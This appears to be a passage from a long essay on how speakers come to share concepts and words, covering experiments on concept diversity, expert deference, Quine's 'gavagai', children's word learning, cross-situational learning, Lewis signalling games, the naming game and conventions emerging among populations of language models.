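In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues tried to measure both of these things. In their first experiment, 1,799 people in the United States answered questions online, half of them about animals and half about politicians. Each participant had one target, such as a finch, and saw all 36 pairs of the other nine animals or politicians on the list. For each pair, they chose the one more similar to the target, such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Every pair came up twice, and participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

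People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they were not just guessing. The researchers estimated the average agreement between two different people at 50%. That figure is hard to interpret. Two people tossing coins would also agree half the time, yet on some questions more than 80% of participants gave the same answer.

The better evidence comes from a statistical model that sorts participants into groups with similar answers. The model favours few groups and allows for people's inconsistency, so careless answers should not show up as separate concepts. With up to 100 people per word, it produced 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. Using a method from ecology for estimating how many species a survey has missed, the researchers concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning in the population.

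Participants were largely unaware of this variety. They expected about two thirds of other people to agree with them, almost regardless of how many actually did. Most people who gave a very rare answer still thought they were in the majority.

A second experiment gave similar results with a different method. A thousand people answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart. Most agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. This time the model found 6 to 11 groups for the animals.

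Differences in how people judge similarity don't by themselves show that they mean different things by "finch", because similarity depends on what one compares. One person may find a penguin more like a chicken than a whale because chickens are birds, and another may find it more like a whale because whales live in the sea. They could still agree about which animals in a zoo were penguins. Marti and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of similarity judgements, but reply that stable differences between people must still reflect some difference in how they think.

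That seems right, but the difference may lie in what people believe about finches or find important about them. Neither experiment asked anyone to pick out a finch. The researchers point out that in the second one, people may have disagreed about the meaning of a word such as "graceful" and not about the seals. A holist counts a difference in beliefs about finches as a difference in meaning, while someone who identifies meaning with reference will say that the participants had different opinions about the same birds.

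The participants' overconfidence matters on either view, because a person who expects others to think as he does has little reason to ask what they mean.

### Relying on experts

People can talk about the same things while knowing very different amounts about them. In 1975 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that many people cannot tell an elm from a beech. When one of them points at a tree and asks "Is that an elm?", he is still asking whether it is an elm. DeVault, Oved and Stone point out in *Societal Grounding is Essential to Meaningful Language Use* (2006) that this would be true even if he falsely believed that no elm grows taller than 30 metres.

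Putnam explained this as a division of linguistic labour. Some members of a community have learned to recognise elms, and the others borrow the meaning of "elm" from these experts, often through a chain of other speakers. Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that this applies to a great many words. One of his examples was the man who only partly grasps the concept of arthritis and mistakenly tells his doctor that the disease has spread to his thigh.

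Burge then imagined the same man, with the same history and aches, in a community where people also use "arthritis" for pains like the one in his thigh. What he tells his doctor there may well be true. The man himself is no different, so the difference in what his word means must come from the community.

Deference of this kind lets people share a referent when their concepts are not much alike. Someone who cannot tell elms from beeches can pass on the news that the elm in the churchyard is diseased, but if he went alone to cut it down, he might cut down a beech instead.

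Deference also determines whose concept changes more during negotiation. Rapaport discusses a physicist who warns her child about electricity, and he thinks that at first the two share only the word. As they talk, the child's concept gradually becomes more like the mother's. The child does nearly all the adjusting, surely because the mother knows more about electricity. This is hard to explain on Rapaport's account, which gives the thing a word refers to very little part in communication.

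DeVault and colleagues argue that an artificial agent would also have to coordinate with a community in this way before its words could mean what its users mean by them. They illustrate this with COREF, a program they had built to describe objects on a screen so that a person could identify them. COREF classified a rectangle as a square if its length divided by its width was at most 1 + ε, where ε is a small tolerance, so it called a slightly oblong shape a square. The user asked whether it meant a rectangle, and it answered no. When the user then said that there was no square, COREF could not interpret the remark and said next that the square was solid.

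COREF did not seem to mean *square* by "square", and DeVault and colleagues attribute this to its lack of a commitment to keep its use of the word in line with other people's. They deny that its inaccurate rule was the reason, since people have inaccurate beliefs about elms and still mean elms. Nor does an agent need sharper perception or experience of squares, since the man who asks about an elm may never have seen one. On their account, an agent must first connect its internal symbol with squares, either by perceiving some or by taking the meaning over from another speaker. It must then keep revising how it applies the symbol in light of what it perceives and what others tell it.

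This may be too demanding, because a stubborn man who ignores such corrections still seems to mean *square* by "square". The researchers could answer that he would at least recognise that someone had contradicted him. They also sketched an improved but unbuilt version of COREF. If told that there was no square, it would ask whether the solid shape was a square, accept the answer and reduce ε. It could learn from one correction only that ε was too large, so it would need other borderline shapes to find out by how much.

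## How a listener works out what a new word refers to

Ben knew which object Ann was pointing at, but he attached the wrong concept to her word. In other cases, the listener may not even know which object the speaker means. An unfamiliar word spoken in a crowded kitchen could refer to almost anything there. A listener has to work out both which object the speaker is talking about and which concept of that object goes with the word.

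### Quine's rabbit

W. V. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960) contains the best-known example of both problems. A linguist is visiting a people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and one of them says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means something like "There's a rabbit". To test the guess, he says "Gavagai?" on other occasions and notes whether the speaker agrees. If the speaker says yes to a brown rabbit and no to a goat, the word means neither "white" nor "animal".

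These tests can mislead the linguist. A speaker who has just seen rabbits nearby may say yes when he sees only a movement in the grass. Another may say no to a rabbit in plain sight because he thinks the linguist wants to shoot it and doesn't have a good shot. But the linguist can correct most of these errors by asking again at other times and asking other people.

It is harder to work out which concept the speaker has in mind. "Gavagai" might mean rabbits, but it might also mean parts of a rabbit that are still attached to it, or brief stages in a rabbit's life. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also a rabbit part and a rabbit stage, so the speaker would say yes to "Gavagai?" on the same occasions whichever of these the word meant. More pointing will eventually show whether the word means the rabbit or the grass, because each sometimes occurs without the other, but it can't show whether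 the word means the rabbit or its parts, because anyone who points at one is also pointing at the other.

The linguist could point at the rabbit's ear, then at its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. If the speaker says yes, the word seems to mean a whole rabbit, since an ear and a foot are different parts. But the linguist had to guess which native word means "same". If that word means "belongs to the same animal as", a speaker who uses "gavagai" for rabbit parts would also say yes.

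Quine thought that a translator could always keep a rival translation consistent with the evidence by making adjustments like this elsewhere. He concluded that quite different translations could fit everything the speakers would ever say or do, and that no further fact would make one of them right. Philosophers call this conclusion the indeterminacy of translation. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that the evidence in physics always fits more than one theory too, and nobody infers from this that there are no physical facts.

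Whoever is right, these rival meanings matter less for matching concepts than they seem to. If two people sort every case alike and draw corresponding inferences, neither could ever be misled by the other's use of the word. The difference between Ann and Ben is more ordinary, because a single question about a blue ball would reveal it. Children mostly face rival meanings of this kind, but they may wait a long time for a case that shows which one is right.

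Quine added that a real linguist would settle on "rabbit" almost at once, because he would assume that the speakers were enough like him to have a short word for rabbits and none for rabbit stages. Children also seem to rely on assumptions, which psychologists have tried to identify.

### Following the speaker's attention

In the early 1990s the psychologist Dare Baldwin gave infants a new toy to play with and kept another in a bucket. While the infant was looking at the first toy, an experimenter looked into the bucket and said a new word. Infants of about 18 months looked up to see where the speaker was looking, and when she later asked for the toy by name, they tended to choose the one from the bucket rather than the one they had been looking at when she said the word. Such checking helps to bring about *joint attention*, in which two people attend to the same thing and are both aware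 of doing so.

Michael Tomasello and his colleagues showed that children use more than the direction of someone's gaze. In one experiment with two-year-olds, an adult said she was going to find "the toma". She took out several objects, frowned at each and put it back, then smiled at another and stopped searching. The children learned the word as a name for the object that ended the search, although they had seen others first. Tomasello concluded that children learn words by working out what other people intend.

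The psychologists Larissa Samuelson and Linda Smith thought some of these findings had a simpler explanation. In another of Tomasello's experiments, toddlers took a new word to name the one object the speaker had not seen before. Samuelson and Smith got the same result by letting children play with one of the objects in an unusual place, which presumably made it stand out in memory. This explanation works less well for Baldwin's infants, because the toy that stood out for them was surely the one they were playing with.

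Even if children are good at reading intentions, this helps mainly when an adult is talking directly and deliberately to them (Fazly, Alishahi and Stevenson, 2010). Children also hear a great deal of other speech, and they may then depend on whatever is prominent in their own view. According to *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning*, this works when the named object is large and central, but at other times the infant may attend to the wrong thing and connect the word with that.

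Joint attention helps a listener identify the object a speaker is naming much more than it helps them identify the concept the word expresses. The infants Baldwin studied could tell which toy the speaker was looking at, but her gaze did not show whether she was naming the toy's kind or its colour.

### Expectations about words

In the 1980s, the psychologist Ellen Markman proposed that children start out expecting a new word to name a whole object rather than a part of it, and expecting each kind of thing to have only one name. These expectations would rule out many possible meanings. In *Propose but verify*, Trueswell, Medina and colleagues (2013) cite evidence that toddlers and adults both favour whole objects, and that both extend a new word more readily to things of the same shape than to things of the same size or colour.

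In 1988, Markman and Gwyn Wachtel tested whether children expect each kind of object to have only one name. They showed three-year-olds pairs of objects, such as a banana and an unfamiliar kitchen gadget, and asked for one of them using a made-up word. The children usually handed over the gadget, apparently because they already had a name for the banana. In other experiments, children were more willing to take a new word as the name of a part if they already knew a name for the whole object. The expectation of one name per kind can thus correct the assumption that words name whole objects, which would otherwise prevent children from learning words like "handle".

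Most researchers accept these results but disagree about where the expectations come from. The children might reason that someone who wanted the banana would have said "banana". Gil Diesendruck and Lori Markson supported this explanation in 2001 by testing three-year-olds with facts instead of names. When a speaker had told the children a fact about one of two objects and then asked for an object by mentioning a different fact, they tended to choose the other object, which an expectation about names could not explain.

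Children may learn their preference for shape. In a 2002 study, Linda Smith and her colleagues spent several weeks teaching 17-month-olds names for objects grouped by shape. The children began to extend other new names to objects of the same shape, and they also learned object names faster outside the laboratory. This suggests that children work out what kind of thing a name is for partly from the first few names they learn.

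Wherever these expectations come from, they help a listener only if the speaker uses words as the listener expects. Most English nouns for solid objects apply to things of similar shape. But Ann had made up a word for a colour, so Ben guessed wrong by relying on an expectation that is usually right.

Ann might have prevented this by saying "This is a bim one" instead of "This is a bim", because that would have suggested a property. The grammar of a sentence gives clues to what its words mean. In a 1990 experiment by Letitia Naigles, two-year-olds watched a video in which a duck pushed a rabbit into a squatting position while both waved their arms. Some children heard "The duck is gorping the bunny" and others heard "The duck and the bunny are gorping". The two actions then appeared on separate screens. Children who had heard the first sentence looked longer at the pushing, while the others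 looked longer at the arm-waving.

Sentence structure gives evidence about which concept of a scene the speaker has in mind, which gaze leaves open. In *Easy Words*, Gleitman and Trueswell (2018) argue that infants first learn words slowly and with some errors, by pairing them with what they see, and later use sentence structure to learn quickly and almost without error. The slow stage has to come first because children can't use the structure of "The duck is gorping the bunny" until they know some of its words.

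The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that sentence structure narrows the choice much less than this suggests. A child who hears "The duck is gorping the bunny" can tell that the duck is doing something to the bunny, but the verb could still mean pushing, tickling or annoying. The child has to look at what is happening to find out which.

### Comparing several scenes

Suppose a child hears a new word while looking at a dog, a ball and a tree, and hears it again while looking at a ball, a cup and a chair. Only the ball was there both times, so the word should mean "ball". Psychologists call this *cross-situational learning*, and it can work even if nobody points at anything.

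Comparing the scenes in which a word is used helps a child work out which object it refers to, but does less to identify the concept. If every ball the child has seen was a round toy, "round thing" and "toy" fit the scenes as well as "ball" does. Hearing someone call a rugby ball a "ball" would rule out "round thing". But some wrong meanings fit every example of the word. No dog can rule out "animal" as the meaning of "dog", because every dog is an animal, so the child has to notice that people do not use the word for cats.

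A listener can narrow down what a word means by noticing when its examples would be an unlikely coincidence under a broader meaning. Suppose one in five of the animals she sees is a dog. If "dog" meant any animal, and people chose which animals to name at random, the chance that her first three examples would all be dogs is 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5, or 1 in 125. If it meant only dogs, all three would have to be dogs. Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum found in 2007 that adults and young children generalise roughly in this way. After seeing three Dalmatians given the same new name, they mostly kept the name for Dalmatians, but after seeing only one, they were more willing to use it for other dogs.

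Yu and Smith (2007), in *Rapid Word Learning Under Uncertainty via Cross-Situational Statistics*, tested whether adults could keep track of many words and objects at once. Thirty-eight students tried to learn 18 made-up words for 18 unusual objects. On each trial they saw two, three or four objects and heard all their names, in an order that didn't show which name went with which object. Each word came up six times, and training lasted less than six minutes. The students then heard each word and chose its object from four pictures, so guessing would have averaged 4.5 correct answers out of 18.

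| Objects and words per trial | Possible pairings per trial | Number of trials | Words learned, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 54 | over 16 |
| 3 | 9 | 36 | over 13 |
| 4 | 16 | 27 | almost 10 |

Many students insisted before the test that they had learned nothing. In a second experiment, also with four objects per trial, students learned about 9.5 of 18 words but only about 5 of 9, even when the nine words came up twice as often. A larger vocabulary produces fewer misleading coincidences, because the same wrong object is less likely to appear repeatedly with a word.

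Yu and Smith thought the students had kept track of several possible objects for each word. Trueswell and colleagues proposed a much simpler method, partly because adults who guessed words from silent scenes had seemed to use it. On this account, a learner guesses one meaning, remembers only that guess, and checks it the next time the word comes up. If the guessed object is missing, the learner guesses again from scratch. Yu and Smith tested people only at the end, so they could not have told the two methods apart.

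Trueswell and colleagues therefore had students choose an object every time they heard a word. In their first experiment, 15 students heard 12 made-up words five times each, always with five pictures. If "zud" meant a bear, one of the pictures always showed a bear. A student who had wrongly chosen a door but remembered the bear should have done better than chance the next time he heard "zud". But after a wrong guess, students were right about 20% of the time, the rate expected from random guessing. After a right guess, they were right nearly half the time.

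The second experiment made remembering easier by showing only two pictures on one of the trials. A student who had chosen the door then had only the bear to remember, but students still did no better than chance when they next chose among five pictures. Their eye movements gave no sign of a hidden memory either. In a third experiment, which used two pictures on several trials in a row, students did slightly better than chance after some wrong guesses, but the researchers doubted that the effect was real.

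Yurovsky and Frank (2014), in *An Integrative Account of Constraints on Cross-Situational Learning*, then ran a more powerful online test with 1,196 people. Each person heard eight new words twice and chose an object both times. For half the words, the object they had chosen the first time reappeared among new ones, and for the other half, an object they had not chosen did. Someone who remembered only their own guess could do no better than chance on the second half.

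People did better than chance on both kinds of trial, even with eight objects on the screen. But they remembered the object they had chosen much better than the others, and they remembered the others less well when there were more objects. A second experiment tested whether people had only recognised a picture they had seen before, by showing the unchosen object again with a different word. People responded differently when the word changed, so they must have connected the object with the original word.

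In the model that best fitted these results, a learner gives about 60% of their attention to the object they guess and divides the rest evenly among the others. An unchosen object therefore gets about 40% when there are two objects, but only about 10% when there are five, as in Trueswell's first experiment. This may be why the 15 students in that experiment showed no sign of remembering the objects they hadn't chosen.

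This is good evidence against the strict version of "propose but verify", at least for adults. *What have we learned from 15 years of research on cross-situational word learning?* (Roembke, Simonetti and colleagues, 2023) also favours a mixed account, but cites evidence that younger children may keep only one guess per word. *Unlearning Incorrect Associations in Word Learning* (Roembke and McMurray, 2025) found that wrong guesses can leave lasting traces. Adults first learned to connect each word with two objects, then were trained to choose only one. If the unwanted connection had been strong, their eye movements still showed signs of it after they had learned to choose correctly.

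A learner who fails to find a word's exact meaning may still have learned something useful. Someone who thinks a word means "food" when it means "apple", for example, will look for it in roughly the right places. In *Learning Partial Word Meanings From Referentially Ambiguous Naming Events*, Schoener, Johnson and Suanda (2025) tested 60 adults on eight made-up words, each standing for an ordinary noun such as "apple". For each word, the adults saw nine pages from children's picture books whose text had contained the noun but had been removed. They had to guess the noun and choose which of two new pages was more likely to go with the word. When they failed to guess the noun, they still chose the right page 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

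These experiments mainly tested how people find the object a word refers to, and people already had concepts for most of the things pictured. At the end of their first experiment, Trueswell and colleagues asked the students what each word meant. Over 97% of the answers were words like "cat" rather than "animal" or "tabby", even though "animal" would have fitted every picture of a cat. The students agreed on the concept because they shared a preference for words at that level of generality, which the experimenters also had.

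### Davidson's triangle

The American philosopher Donald Davidson, who took up many of Quine's ideas, asked what determines which thing a word or thought is about. When a child sees a table and says "table", the causes of her saying it include the table, the light coming from it and the pattern the light makes on her retina. Why is her word about the table and not the pattern?

Davidson argued in the 1980s and 1990s that the question of what a child is reacting to has no answer without a second creature. Suppose a child and her father both react to a table, and to each other's reactions. The patterns on their retinas are different, but the chains of causes leading to their reactions meet at the table. Davidson called this *triangulation*. Her father's reactions can also help the child find out that she is wrong. If she says "table" and he does not react as he usually does to tables, she has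 a reason to look again.

One objection is that the triangle locates the common cause but doesn't determine which concept the two creatures have of it. Ann, Ben and the red ball formed a triangle, since each saw the ball and saw the other react to it, but Ann was thinking of its colour and Ben of its shape.

Davidson was aware of this difficulty. He could answer that two people's reactions must be compared over many occasions, and that Ann and Ben would soon react differently to a blue ball. That would distinguish colour from shape, but rabbits and rabbit parts would still produce the same reactions every time. Davidson accepted that some indeterminacy of this kind would remain and thought it harmless. He compared it to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which give different numbers for the same temperature.

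## How a group settles on a label for a concept it already shares

Suppose Ann and Ben had both sorted the nine objects by colour from the start. They would have matching concepts of red and blue but would still have to settle which made-up word goes with which colour. In *Convention*, Lewis described such problems as *signalling games*. A sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal, a receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act, and both benefit if the act suits the state. One of his examples was the story of Paul Revere, in which a sexton hangs one lantern in a church tower if British troops are coming by land and two if they are coming by sea, so that Revere can give the right warning.

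### Two colours and two words

The simplest version has two states, two signals and two acts. Ann looks into a bag that is equally likely to hold a red ball or a blue one, and says "bim" or "dax". Ben cannot see into the bag and has to guess the colour. If he is right, they each score a point.

Ann has four possible rules for choosing a word for each colour, and Ben has four for turning words into guesses. The table shows how often they would score with each of the 16 pairs of rules.

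| Ann's rule | Ben: bim = red, dax = blue | Ben: bim = blue, dax = red | Ben: always red | Ben: always blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bim" for red, "dax" for blue | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| "dax" for red, "bim" for blue | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| always "bim" | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| always "dax" | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Exactly two pairs are perfect codes. Swapping the two words turns one code into the other and changes nobody's score, so Ann and Ben have no reason to prefer either one. In *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, Skyrms (2008) calls the meaning of such signals "purely conventional", because it depends only on which code the players have settled into.

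They could also end up with no code at all. If Ann always says "bim", Ben learns nothing from it and may as well always guess red, and then it makes no difference what she says. They score only half the time, but neither can do better by changing alone.

Lewis assumed that the players choose rationally and have common knowledge of their situation. According to *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple learning, which require much less of the players.

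### Learning a code by trial and error

One such form of learning needs only jars and paper tickets. Ann has a jar for each colour, and each jar starts with one "bim" ticket and one "dax" ticket. Ben has a jar for each word, and each starts with one "red" ticket and one "blue" ticket. When Ann sees the ball, she draws a ticket at random from the jar for its colour and says the word on it. Ben draws a ticket at random from the jar for that word and guesses the colour on it. They put both tickets back, and if the guess was right, each adds another ticket of the same kind to the jar they drew from.

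Here is how four rounds might go. The last four columns show what each jar contains after the round.

| Round | Ball | Ann says | Ben guesses | Ann's red jar | Ann's blue jar | Ben's "bim" jar | Ben's "dax" jar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | bim | blue (wrong) | 1 bim, 1 dax | 1 bim, 1 dax | 1 red, 1 blue | 1 red, 1 blue |
| 2 | red | dax | red (right) | 1 bim, 2 dax | 1 bim, 1 dax | 1 red, 1 blue | 2 red, 1 blue |
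| 3 | blue | bim | blue (right) | 1 bim, 2 dax | 2 bim, 1 dax | 1 red, 2 blue | 2 red, 1 blue |
| 4 | red | dax | red (right) | 1 bim, 3 dax | 2 bim, 1 dax | 1 red, 2 blue | 3 red, 1 blue |

Their chance of scoring has risen from 50% to about 59%. They are moving towards a code in which "dax" means red, only because of the tickets they happened to draw in the second round. If Ben had guessed red in the first round, they would have started towards the other code. Neither has proposed anything, and neither needs to know that they are playing with someone else. This is a good answer to Quine's worry that the first convention would already have required a language.

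With two equally likely states, this kind of learning leads to a perfect code with probability 1. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, credit the proof to Argiento and colleagues. But the learning can take a long time. Barrett (2006), in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, ran the game 1,000 times for a million rounds each. The success rate was typically above 99.9% by the end, but in three runs it was still below 80%.

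### Getting stuck with half a code

With three colours, the players may never reach a perfect code. Suppose the ball can also be yellow and there is a third word, "wug". Ann might come to use both "bim" and "wug" for red, and "dax" for blue and yellow. Ben then always gets red right, but when he hears "dax" he has to guess between blue and yellow. They score in two thirds of the rounds.

They could solve this by using "wug" for yellow. But if only Ann tries it, Ben guesses red and neither scores. If only Ben switches and guesses yellow when he hears "wug", he is wrong, because Ann says it only for red. They would have to change together, which is very unlikely because their jars now hold so many tickets for the old habits.

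Game theorists call this *partial pooling*. In Barrett's simulations, 9.6% of runs with three states were still scoring less than 80% of the time after a million rounds, as were 21.9% of runs with four states and 59.4% with eight. More practice hardly helped, as 19 of 100 runs with four states were still failing after 100 million rounds. Hu and colleagues proved that players can get stuck permanently in codes like Ann and Ben's, where some words are synonyms and others are ambiguous.

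A perfect code is also less likely when some states are more common than others. If nine balls in ten are red, Ben does well by always guessing red, so what Ann says hardly matters. Skyrms describes work by Simon Huttegger and others showing that, for this reason, evolving populations can end up without a code even with only two states. When Barrett made one of three states come up 80% of the time, none of 100 runs produced a perfect code.

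The players can avoid many of these failures if they have spare words or learn differently. In one set of Barrett's simulations, adding a fourth word to the three-state game cut the failure rate from 12% to 1.5%, although the players ended up with synonyms. Removing tickets after a wrong guess also helped, up to a point, because it let the players forget bad habits. In the simulations in *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling*, populations also got stuck less often when children sometimes learned their parents' signals wrongly.

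People seem to use a better method than the jars. According to *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis-Skyrms signaling games* (2021), experiments suggest that they keep a rule while it works and change it after several failures in a row. Waiting for a second failure prevents them from losing a perfect code over one misheard word. Two players who learn this way reach a perfect code with probability 1 for any number of states, as long as there are as many signals and acts as states. Shearer, in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, proved a similar result for another simple learning rule. Learners who start without a language can therefore end up with a partial code, but only under some learning rules.

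### From two players to a population

In a larger group, Ann and Ben may settle on "bim" for red while two of their neighbours settle on "dax". The *naming game*, which the computer scientist Luc Steels devised in the 1990s, is a model of how a population can still end up with one word. Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues (2006), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, studied a very simple version. Everyone starts without a word for a certain object, and the following steps repeat:

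1. Pick two agents at random, one as speaker and one as hearer.
2. The speaker utters one of the words it has for the object, or invents one if it has none.
3. If the hearer does not have that word, it adds the word to its list.
4. If the hearer already has the word, both agents keep it and delete all their others.

The population is certain to agree on one word eventually. Whatever words the agents have, there is always some chance that one agent will speak twice in a row to each of the others and use the same word every time. The first time, the hearer learns the word if it did not have it, and the second time, it drops any others. This sequence is very unlikely, but anything with a fixed chance will happen sooner or later, and once everyone has only the same word, the agreement is permanent.

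Agreement usually comes much sooner than that. In simulations, the number of games needed to reach agreement grew roughly as N^(3/2), where N is the number of agents. A population four times as large therefore needs about eight times as many games, or twice as many per agent.

A rough calculation explains the exponent. Early on, the agents invent about N/2 different words. If each agent knows k of them, the hearer knows the speaker's word with a probability of about k ÷ (N/2), or 2k/N. A failed game adds one word to the population's lists, while a successful one removes about 2k, because both agents delete nearly all their words. The lists stop growing when gains and losses balance, which happens when 2k/N × 2k is about 1, so k is about half the square root of N. With 10,000 agents, each would know about 50 words at the peak. The whole population's lists then contain about N × √N/2 words,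 and since most games add only one, reaching the peak takes on the order of N^(3/2) games. In the simulations, agreement followed on the same time scale.

For a long time, most games fail. Then one word becomes more common than the others and quickly replaces them. This replacement takes up a smaller share of the total time in larger populations. Baronchelli and colleagues compare it to the way new words such as "blog" spread slowly at first and then seem to be everywhere.

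### Populations of language models

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, replaced these simple agents with large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Each population had 24 copies of one model. In each game, two copies chose from the same ten letters without seeing each other's choice. Each gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. The instructions described a two-player game and did not mention a population. Each copy could see only its own last five games.

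All four models the researchers tested reached agreement on one letter, three of them within about 15 rounds of play across the population. Populations of 200 agents also agreed, as did agents choosing from all 26 letters.

The agents in the naming game reach agreement by following four rules, so their agreement is less surprising than which letter they settled on. Agents running Llama 3.1 chose Q and M about equally often when they had no past games to go on, yet their populations tended to settle on M. The bias appeared by an agent's third game. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q and then Q against a partner's M chose M next 85% of the time, but an agent that had played these two games in the opposite order chose Q only 45% of the time. This gave M a small lead, which later games increased.

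Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction could strengthen, create or reverse a preference for a word. For example, single agents of four models had nearly the same tendencies when choosing between "her" and "his", but populations of two models converged on "her" and populations of the other two on "his". Larger populations were also more predictable. Above a certain size, which ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, a population that reached agreement always agreed on the same word, so the outcome was not a matter of chance even if the label was arbitrary.

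Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested whether a few stubborn agents could overturn an established letter by always playing the other one. In experiments with people, this had taken about 25% of the group. Among the language models, it took from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and which letter was established. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any stubborn agents.

### Whether the models only remember the game

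Language models are trained on a great deal of game theory. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the agents may therefore be repeating what they learned in training about how such games turn out. They showed 14 models the game's instructions and asked whether the setup reminded them of any theory. Most identified it as a coordination game and answered that the best move after a success is to repeat the same choice. Many also predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg add that the simulation's code includes a rule that drops other words after a match, so it is trivial that agents repeat a successful choice.

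In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that this rule is a standard part of the naming game and explains only how a pair agrees. If every pair kept its first successful letter, different pairs would keep different letters and the population would never agree. They asked several models whether the game involved one opponent or a whole population, and every answer was one opponent. Knowing the theory also would not show an agent whether to favour Q or M, or lead it to give up an established letter because a minority kept playing another.

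This reply shows fairly convincingly that the agents were not following a remembered script for the whole population, but they might still have behaved differently if they had not read about coordination. An agent that has learned from books to repeat what worked and to copy its partner after a failure could produce much of what the researchers saw, and the researchers accept that agents may draw on such knowledge. Barrie and Törnberg note that people do this too, since economics students reach the textbook outcome in coordination games more often than others do.

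### Codes for harder tasks

Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *GLOSSOGEN*, gave language models a more demanding task than choosing a letter. Two agents have to save a cube-shaped alien, which may have several of 14 conditions. One agent can see the alien's symptoms and treat it, while the other has the treatment instructions. Every character they send takes a second. In some runs, the agents could also discuss their performance between rounds without using up time.

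When the agents had 2,000 seconds, they used English and nearly always succeeded. With 150 seconds, they often developed a code, but only if they could talk between rounds. One pair used "@L12gA" for an instruction to sound a gentle tone near all six faces for 12 seconds, starting from the left. Even then, most rounds failed. Two weaker models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, did not develop codes.

Unlike Ann and Ben with their jars, these agents already had a language. They could agree on abbreviations in plain English, as Russell's parliament of elders could have done if the elders had been able to speak. A newcomer that replaced one of the agents did not see those discussions, only earlier messages and what the agents had done in response. Newcomers did better on average the more rounds they saw. They also asked about signs they did not understand, for instance by sending "P7?". Llama 3.3 learned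 some of the codes that a stronger model had invented, although it could not invent its own.

In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) ran a game closer to Lewis's, in which language models could not discuss their code. The sender saw four of eight objects, which differed in colour, shape and size, and had to indicate one of the four with a short string of letters. The receiver saw the same four and chose one, so guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Both then learned the correct answer. All the models could see their last 20 games, and some could also keep a private notebook.

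| Possible signals | Correct in the last 50 of 200 rounds, with a notebook | Without a notebook |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54% | 54% |
| 25 | 87% | 75% |
| 64 | 76% | 58% |

With eight signals for eight objects, the agents had no spare signals, and if they used one signal for two objects early on, they rarely corrected the mistake. Extra signals made such mistakes easier to repair, as in Barrett's simulations. With 64 signals, agents without a notebook did no better when they could see 40 past games instead of 20, which suggests that they needed a settled record of the code more than a longer history. Even with a notebook, the code was sometimes unstable because some senders kept reassigning signals that the receiver had already learned. These results come from one small model and at most eight runs per condition, so the exact percentages may not be reliable.

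### What the players already share

In all of these experiments, someone has divided the world into cases before the game begins. Ben can guess only the colours that Ann can see. In the naming game, a hearer who does not know a word learns which object the speaker meant, perhaps because the speaker points at it, and the hearer cannot misinterpret the pointing. The letter game has no objects, so its players agree on a label without agreeing on what it refers to. The alien task used 14 conditions fixed in advance. Talebirad and colleagues listed all eight objects in the instructions to both agents, and they acknowledge that the agents were attaching signals to "an already structured meaning space".

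Without this help, two players could get a perfect score even if they had different concepts. Suppose Ann again sorts by colour and Ben by shape, and the bag only ever holds the red ball or the blue cube. Ann has a jar for each colour, while Ben's tickets say "ball" and "cube". They will learn a perfect code just as before, with a word that means red to Ann and ball to Ben. If someone then puts a blue ball in the bag, Ann will say her word for blue and Ben will guess a cube. More practice with the jars will not give them a code that works for all the objects, because Ann has no jars for shapes and Ben has no tickets for colours.

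## Why concepts are slower to acquire than labels

Concepts often seem to take longer to learn than labels. Ben could repeat "bim" perfectly after hearing it once, and an agent in the naming game learns a new word in a single exchange, although a whole population takes much longer to agree on one. But many two-year-olds who can recite "one, two, three" cannot hand over three biscuits when asked.

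Such a delay may occur because the child does not yet have the concept, or because she has it but has not worked out that this word expresses it. It is hard to tell which, since she will make much the same mistakes either way.

### Learning a word from one hearing

Psychologists call the quick first step in learning a word *fast mapping*. The term comes from Carey and her colleague Elsa Bartlett, who taught children the word "chromium" as a name for olive green. *Acquiring a Single New Word* (1978) describes how a nursery teacher would point out two trays to a child and ask for the chromium one, "not the red one". The child could fetch the right tray without paying attention to the new word.

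At least a week later, another adult showed the children nine colours and asked for the chromium one. Eight of the 19 three-year-olds chose olive, but so did six of 20 children who had never heard the word, so this is not clear evidence of learning. The children's answers to questions like "Is cold a color?" are more convincing. Four of the eight children who understood these questions said that chromium was a colour but that "tearval", a nonsense word, was not, so they had apparently learned from one hearing that "chromium" was a colour word.

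About ten weeks later, the children heard the teacher use the word twice more. Even then, only one child both understood it correctly and used it for olive. Two treated it as another word for green. Others seemed to know that olive had its own name but could not remember it, including one who said "I forgot". Carey called this slower stage *extended mapping*. Swingley later pointed out that fewer than one in ten of the children seemed to have learned the intended meaning, although the experiment had become famous as a demonstration of how quickly children learn words.

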